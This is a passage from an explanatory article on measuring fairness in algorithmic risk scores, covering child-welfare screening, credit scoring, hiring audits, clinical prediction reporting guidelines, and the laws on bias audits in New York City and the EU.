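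Both figures are hard to relate to what families experience because the developers mostly tested the tool on individual children, while staff see only the highest score in the household. Black and non-Black children were about equally common at most score levels. Once the ACLU grouped children into households, 33% of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Using the highest score also tends to give larger families higher scores. If 15% of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children would include at least one such child. The real effect is smaller because siblings' scores are related. The ACLU also found that Black households scored higher even than non-Black households of the same size.

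The developers and other researchers had defended the tool's fairness partly by citing AUCs within racial groups. The ACLU added cross-group AUCs and found much worse results for Black people however it grouped the scores. As with COMPAS, different base rates could explain the gap, since removals were more common among Black children. The ACLU's objection to using removal as the outcome is more serious, because removal is an official decision that the tool can influence. A high AUC may therefore partly mean that the tool predicts how the agency already treats families.

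In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the county's decisions instead of the score, using 79,725 reports of neglect from before and after the tool's introduction. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan have a stake in the result, since the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* names them as the tool's creators.

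Before they had the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among high-risk families, where investigation was usually the default. It lasted in that group, but the overall gap partly returned in later years. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, but the evidence for this was weaker.

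Rittenhouse and colleagues also report errors, which they divide by all reports in the group, as Amsterdam did:

| Share of all reports | White: before | White: after | Black: before | Black: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, but a child was removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no child was removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

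These percentages differ greatly from the ordinary error rates, FNR and FPR. Over the whole period, the paper's totals imply an FNR of roughly 30% in both groups, and an FPR of about 47% for Black children and 38% for white children.

The shares of missed cases and unnecessary investigations fell for both white and Black children, which Rittenhouse and colleagues take as a sign that both groups benefited. The drop in missed cases is less convincing evidence, because removals were becoming rarer anyway. Among abuse reports, which the county always investigates and the tool doesn't affect, the removal rate fell by about 25% for white children and 20% for Black children, while missed cases fell by only 22% and 11%, respectively. The drop in unnecessary investigations is better evidence, since fewer removals would have raised that share.

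### What caseworkers do with a score

A default can change decisions even if staff pay little attention to the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied a related tool in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers there saw the score after their first discussion and could ignore it. The researchers transcribed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score.

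Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with them and disregarded those in the middle of the scale. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, saying, for instance, that the tool put too much weight on a family's history or had no information about the current report. They dismissed one report despite a score of 19 because they thought the concerns were old. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

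They also found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but there were too few reports to rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval includes an increase of almost 80% in the odds of an investigation for a score ten points higher.

The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score were later removed, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. Caseworkers never discussed these percentages. They therefore had no threshold of the kind an audit assumes, and error rates calculated at a score of 15, for example, would not describe any decision they made.

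### Credit scores and the Gini coefficient

Lenders often report ranking accuracy as a Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. It equals the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, with ties counting for neither. In group A of the running example, the score ranks 61.2% of pairs correctly and 10.3% wrongly, so the Gini coefficient is 0.51 and the AUC is 0.754. A useless score has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a perfect one has 1.

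The Gini coefficient contains the same information as AUC, so it has the same limitations. It also doubles any gap between groups. An AUC difference of 0.05 becomes a Gini difference of 0.10, so a limit set for one measure is wrong for the other.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, evaluate a model that adds a machine-learning correction to a traditional scorecard, which assigns a visible number of points to each fact about the applicant. On 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, the scorecard alone had an AUC of 0.719 and a Gini coefficient of 0.438. The combined model had an AUC of 0.776 and a Gini coefficient of 0.552.

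The next analysis looked at people with "thin files", who have little or no credit history. It used surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys didn't record whether people repaid loans, so the model predicted who owned a bank account, as a stand-in for whom a lender might consider at all. Its results therefore can't show how often it would wrongly refuse a creditworthy borrower.

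The model's AUC was 0.869 overall and 0.840 for people with thin files, which Kanziga and colleagues defined by education, phone access and formal work. The interval for the thin-file AUC runs from 0.770 to 0.911 because only about 37 of the 1,559 thin-file people in the test had an account. For this group, the model's probabilities were less useful than its ranking. Its Brier score was 0.023, about the same as the score from giving everyone the group's base rate of 2.4%.

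### Parity within parts of a credit model

Kanziga and colleagues examined who gets a score that a lender can explain. They grouped people by how much of their score came from the scorecard and how much from the machine-learning correction. The group where the correction played its largest role contained 59% of people. It included 68% of people with primary education or less, compared with 36% of those with more, and 66% of rural people, compared with 48% of urban people. The shares of men and women in this group were almost equal.

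Part of this difference comes from the definition. When the scorecard gives someone a low probability, even a small correction makes up a large share of their score, so groups with few account holders tend to fall in the less explainable part. The finding still matters to a rural applicant who asks why a lender refused them.

They also measured the equalized-odds gap, the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR, both overall and within parts of the model:

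| Groups compared | Everyone | Score mostly from the scorecard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.104 | 0.437 | 0.097 |
| Rural and urban | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.101 |
| Less and more educated | 0.537 | 0.860 | 0.319 |
| Other countries and Kenya | 0.266 | 0.651 | 0.282 |

The gap between women and men is four times as wide in the scorecard part as it is overall. An overall check would miss this, but the scorecard part contains only about 300 people in the test. Most of them have high scores, and selecting people by their scores can distort error rates. Kanziga and colleagues warn that these figures describe the model's behaviour and don't establish unfairness within each part.

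They leave out the remaining part, where the correction matters most, and call the gap there undefined because the model predicted no account holders in the comparison groups. But the true positive rate (TPR) divides by the number of people who have the outcome, so it is zero in those groups, not undefined. The model predicted almost no account holders in any group there, so the gap is close to zero. This near-equality is useless because the model missed nearly all of the roughly 180 account holders in that part.

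The paper also states that every characteristic except gender fails a common test of selection rates, in which a ratio below 0.8 counts as a failure. But its own table shows that gender fails too, since the model selected women at 43% of the rate for men.

### Searching for less discriminatory models

Coston and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy can have very different gaps between groups, so a lender can look for one that disadvantages a group less. The lender first decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose. It then trains many versions, for example by dropping variables or changing their weights, and picks the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough.

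The ACLU reanalysed the Allegheny tool, which used records of whether anybody in a household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, or had qualified for public benefits. Juvenile probation records affected 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of reports about other households. Retraining the tool without them lowered its AUC from 0.739 to 0.737 and reduced the share of affected families labelled high risk by over 10%.

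Leaving out every variable that records whether something has ever happened had the same small effect on AUC. Among reports listing five or more people, removing them narrowed the racial gap in recommended investigations from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The county could therefore have reduced the gap somewhat with almost no loss of ranking accuracy, but most of it would have remained. The ACLU also objects to these variables because a family can never change them, which is a reason to drop them even if the gap stays the same.

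AUC alone is a weak test of whether two models are equally good. On the Taiwanese data, a pure machine-learning model and Kanziga and colleagues' combined model had almost identical AUCs, 0.775 and 0.776. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.177 and 0.136. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have scored about 0.172. A search should therefore also compare the models' calibration and their net benefit at the threshold the lender will use.

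The chosen model also needs to be tested on new data. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with an independent error of about 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be around 5 points, just by luck. Models tested on the same people have similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the chosen model will still tend to look fairer than it is.

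### Hiring tools that pass on average

Hiring audits typically compare how often a tool selects people from each group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The company trained a model for each client and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

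Overall, the hiring tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% threshold below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. The company's own researchers had reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, as US guidelines require for employers. They counted a position as disadvantaging a group if its selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

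| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that disadvantaged the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Averages across jobs can hide unequal recommendation rates because a tool may favour a group for one job and disfavour it for another. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives the example of warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. If the tool recommends 70 Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30 for the finance job, and 50 white applicants for each, both groups have an overall rate of 50%. But in finance, the Black rate is only 60% of the white rate.

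The true number of affected positions may be higher. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs. In positions with few applicants, a difference in selection rates can also fail to reach significance. With 100 applicants from each group and selection rates of 58% and 45%, the ratio is 78%, but the difference isn't significant even before the correction.

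The company had tried to remove bias from each model it built, and outside researchers confirmed this for the seven they inspected. As in Amsterdam, a model that was fair during development could still be unfair among the people who later applied.

### Why hiring audits leave out AUC and error rates

To calculate an AUC or a false negative rate, an auditor needs to know who would have done the job well, and employers never find this out about people they reject. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how accurate the models were or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

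The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people who had played the games. An AUC for that task would measure how well the model identifies people who resemble current staff. If an employer had overlooked good candidates from some group in the past, a model with a high AUC could still give such candidates low scores.

An auditor can learn very little about a tool's errors from its selection rates. Suppose half of the applicants in each group could do the job well. The overall selection rates at pymetrics would then be consistent both with a tool that missed no capable applicants and with one that missed 83% of the capable white applicants and 95% of the capable Black applicants.

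A tool that picked people at random would pass a test of selection rates, although its AUC would be 0.5. The score in the running example would fail that test if a flag meant a job interview, because it flags 50% of people in A and only 20% in B, so B's rate is 40% of A's. Yet the score is calibrated and ranks people equally well in both groups. The same tool can therefore pass an audit of selection rates and fail an audit of accuracy, or the reverse, and an employer without outcome data can audit only selection rates.

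Group measures do not detect whether the same company's models repeatedly reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the 3% expected if each position had independently rejected people at the average rate of 41.8%. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models and found that every applicant would have got at least 52 recommendations. But when they simulated people applying to a realistic range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

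## What reviews, reporting guidelines and laws ask for

Hospitals can usually find out what happened to their patients, so medical researchers can compare AUCs, calibration and error rates between groups, which hiring auditors often can't do. Reviews of published models suggest that many researchers don't make these comparisons. Those who do can choose from dozens of measures, and reviewers, guidelines and laws favour different ones.

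### How often studies compare groups

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 papers on predicting heart disease and 22 on predicting severe COVID-19, all found in a November 2023 search and cited enough to count as influential. None used a fairness metric, a term the review uses for measures such as equalized odds, equal PPV or equal selection rates. Comparing AUCs between sexes or races was "somewhat common", but papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness.

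All six metrics that Rountree and colleagues list require a yes-or-no decision, so a paper could compare AUC and calibration in every group and still count as having used none of them. The count of zero therefore doesn't show that nobody compared groups. Two of the six metrics are equivalent, since groups with equal true positive rates also have equal false negative rates. The review is also weak evidence of recent practice, because papers take time to collect citations. A quick search in January 2025, with no minimum number of citations, found five new models whose developers had made fairness metrics a core part of their testing.

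Rountree and colleagues partly blame a lack of diverse data. Of the 14 heart papers that recorded race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from a single group. The number of people with the outcome in each smaller group matters more than that share. One of the COVID-19 papers used over 9 million records, so even a group that made up 1% of them would have had about 90,000 people.

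In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, only 8 reported results by race, sex or social position, or tried to reduce bias. Another 8 acknowledged possible disparities without testing for them, and 105 didn't mention the subject.

One study, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, did report ranking accuracy and calibration together. Its AUC was 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for white patients, and the average predicted risk matched the average actual risk in both groups. Because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, the study also measured the typical size of the errors, which was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for the other groups. These figures are much more informative than the AUCs alone, but the AUC difference has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the true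 gap could be 0.05. None of the figures shows how many patients a clinic would wrongly treat.

### Verdicts on 63 measures

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest assessment of the measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024, followed up references, and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. The preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), had 62 metrics from 41 publications.

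Only 19 of the 63 metrics were designed for health care. Thirty-three depend on a threshold, and Matos and colleagues object that researchers often choose the threshold without a clinical reason. For instance, Yang and colleagues tested intensive-care models at a threshold of 0.5 for demonstration and found higher false positive rates among older, Black and female patients.

Only one metric measures clinical utility, the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. The preprint's guidance on the main types of measure is as follows:

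| Difference between groups in | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended | Pair it with a calibration measure |
| Calibration error | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking accuracy |
| TPR and FPR, reported separately | Use with caution | Report both, at a relevant threshold |
| PPV and its counterpart for unflagged people | Use with caution | Report both, at a relevant threshold |
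| Equalized odds as one number | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two rates |
| Cross-group AUC and equity-scaled AUC | Inadvisable | Too little validation and detail |
| Accuracy | Inadvisable | It treats all errors alike |
| Selection rates | Use with caution | Only if groups should have equal risk |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Where the benefit lies in true negatives |

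Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs because AUC measures only ranking accuracy and requires no threshold. AUC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it has to be reported with a calibration measure. They prefer calibration plots to a single number for each group because the usual numbers treat overestimates and underestimates alike and depend on how the researcher sorts people into bins. Suppose a score is 10 percentage points too high for everyone in one group and 10 points too low for everyone in another. Both groups have a calibration error of 0.10, so the gap between them is zero, but doctors using the score would overtreat the first group and undertreat the second.

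Even a comparison of AUCs needs to be defined, because it can be a difference or a ratio. Matos and colleagues subtract one group's AUC from the other's, whereas Byrd and colleagues divided them when they tested the Deterioration Index, a commercial score for hospital patients, on 13,737 people. Their lowest ratio was 0.93, for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. A ratio makes a gap look smaller than it is because a score that is no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, not 0. If an evaluator accepted any ratio of at least 0.8, a score could pass with an AUC of 0.625 in one group and 0.5 in the other.

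The objection to equalized odds is that a single number doesn't show which error is unequal. At the 0.8 threshold in the running example, the TPRs differ by 28.8 points and the FPRs by 17.6. Some researchers would report the larger gap, 28.8, and others the average, 23.2. Swapping the two gaps would change neither figure, but if a flag meant detention, the swapped tool would be much worse for people without the outcome. Reporting the gaps separately solves this problem, and the objection doesn't imply that unequal error rates are harmless.

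Matos and colleagues also doubt that equality should be the goal. They point out that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, although the gap is the same. They would instead set a minimum acceptable performance for every group, but they don't say what it should be.

### Whether to report cross-group AUC

The advice against cross-group AUC is less convincing. Matos and colleagues say the metric lacks a clear motivation, enough detail to implement and thorough clinical validation. But Kallus and Zhou gave an exact formula for it and argued that it is needed because within-group AUCs don't show how members of one group rank against members of another.

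The recommended pair of AUC and calibration catches the most obvious fault of this kind, because raising every score in group B would show up in B's calibration plot. But the pair misses the difference in the running example, where the AUCs are equal and calibration is perfect, yet the cross-group AUCs are 0.883 and 0.600. A person from B with the outcome ranks below a person from A without it in 23.8% of pairs, while a person from A with the outcome ranks below a person from B without it in only 3.9%.

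That fact matters to a clinic with one waiting list, even if no better score is available. It seems right to report cross-group AUCs where groups compete for the same places, but not to require that they be equal, because closing the gap can destroy calibration.

Lack of validation was a fairer complaint in October 2024, when the main search ended, than it is now. Wang and colleagues have since calculated cross-group values for the PREVENT heart-risk equations on 166,088 people. Their results also give a reason for care, because the order of the groups by the AUC built from these comparisons changed when they accounted for length of follow-up. Matos and colleagues may have softened their view slightly. Their preprint named cross-group AUC as an example of a metric introduced with minimal justification, while the published version names equity-scaled AUC instead. They still call both metrics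 "inadvisable".

### When the outcome is in doubt

In their review, Matos and colleagues advise evaluators to decide whether they trust the recorded outcomes before choosing a measure. AUC, calibration and error rates all depend on those outcomes being correct. If the records reflect unequal access to care, the review suggests measures that don't use outcomes, such as selection rates.

The preprint's example is the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted cost and so missed many sick Black patients. The preprint suggests that a measure that doesn't use outcomes might have revealed the problem earlier. But an auditor looking for equal selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They made up 12% of the patients in the study and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they were about one and a half times as likely to qualify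 as white patients.

The comparison has to account for illness. Conditional statistical parity, which the review recommends in some circumstances, compares selection rates among people who are alike on a factor that ought to affect the decision. Here that factor could be the number of chronic conditions, so Black and white patients with the same number would need the same chance of a place. The method depends on choosing a suitable factor and recording it equally well in both groups. If doctors diagnose fewer of the conditions that members of one group have, those patients will look healthier than they are, and the test will miss part of the disparity.

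### What a medical study should report

Guidance on measuring performance in general is more settled. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can't have a better expected score than one with the true probabilities. It should also either measure only statistical performance or correctly weigh the harms of false positives and false negatives. Seventeen measures meet both requirements and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines PPV and TPR, meets neither.

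Accuracy illustrates the problem with improper measures. Suppose a treatment is worth giving at a risk of 0.1 or more. In group B of the running example, the true risks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so everyone should get the treatment. A second model wrongly assigns a risk of 0.02 to the 500 people whose true risk is 0.2.

| Group B, threshold 10% | True probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
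| People flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| People with the outcome who are missed | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 41% | 71% |
| Net benefit | 0.344 | 0.289 |

Accuracy is higher for the wrong model because it weights all errors equally, so the 400 avoided false alarms outweigh the 100 missed cases. Net benefit weights each miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, as the threshold implies, and is higher for the correct model. Van Calster and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When they recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to fit the 894 women in their study, its probabilities improved but most summary measures of its yes-or-no decisions got worse.

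They consider four items essential in any report on a medical model:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, plotted over the range of reasonable thresholds
- a plot of the scores of people with the outcome and people without it

Error rates are optional extras, and should appear in pairs. The list doesn't require separate results for each group, although the guidance mentions calibration plots by group as a way to assess fairness. Repeating all four items for each group would cover most of what an evaluator needs. The plot of scores is especially useful, as the running example shows:

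| Score | A: with outcome | A: without | B: with outcome | B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8% | 39.0% | 24.4% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.8 | 67.8% | 24.4% | 39.0% | 6.8% |

Each column adds up to 100%. The bottom row gives both groups' TPR and FPR at the 0.8 threshold, and adding the middle row to it gives the rates at 0.5. Readers can also calculate every within-group and cross-group AUC from the columns. A study that published these distributions would let readers work out the measures it had left out.

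The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that papers on medical prediction models should report, drawn up after two surveys of researchers, clinicians and others. One item explicitly calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key groups. Others cover whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across groups, how they prepared the data, and what they did to make the model fair. Reporting how researchers assessed the outcome in each group could reveal unequal testing, which comparing AUCs cannot do.

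The checklist specifies no fairness measure and sets no limit on gaps between groups. Collins and colleagues stress that it covers how to report a study, not how to carry one out or judge its quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for judging quality and risk of bias. In the running example, a paper could satisfy the item on group performance by reporting an AUC of 0.754 for each group, with confidence intervals, and never mention that people without the outcome are 3.6 times as likely to be flagged in A as in B.

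The guidelines also differ on confidence intervals. *TRIPOD+AI* calls for them on performance estimates, and Matos and colleagues complain that fairness studies rarely report them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend them for most measures but not for net benefit, where they say the use of intervals is under debate. Intervals seem necessary for comparisons between groups, because the smallest group often has few people with the outcome.

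A single report can also go out of date. Davis and colleagues trained models on US veterans' surgery records from 2013 and tracked the models' performance from 2014 to 2023. For the model that predicted pneumonia, the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients grew over time. Matos and colleagues advise against using accuracy, and a change in how common pneumonia was could have affected the gap. The result is still a good reason to repeat group comparisons after a hospital starts using a model.

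### What laws measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a much simpler calculation. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it gives scores, the auditor makes the same comparison using the share of each group that scores above the full sample's median. The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

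Suppose the scores in the running example rank job applicants, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.5 or above. That is 80% of A and 50% of B, so the selection ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. The median score among all 2,000 people is 0.5. Half of A and a fifth of B score above it, so the scoring ratio is 20/50, or 0.40. The result for the same tool depends on which formula applies, and neither formula uses AUC, calibration or any information about who would do the job well.

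The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. Removing sex or race from a model doesn't guarantee a better ratio. In Ravindranath and colleagues' study of nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients, leaving out such characteristics increased the gap in selection rates between the sexes from 0.038 to 0.134.

A ratio below 80% can be a warning sign under US employment law, but it doesn't settle a case. Disparate impact law covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and a worker can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve as well. Evidence of accuracy therefore matters at these later stages, as does a search for similar models with smaller gaps. Matos and colleagues warn that the 80% rule is neither necessary nor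 sufficient to represent this law.

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law weakened in 2025. In April, the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive its funding. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers, because Congress wrote that right into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

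The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring accuracy and fairness together. High-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and welfare, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Developers must also check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. But the Act doesn't specify which metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Matos and colleagues think conditional statistical parity fits EU non-discrimination law best, because it allows for legitimate differences between groups.

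The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Developers can find the date that applies to them in the current text of the Act.
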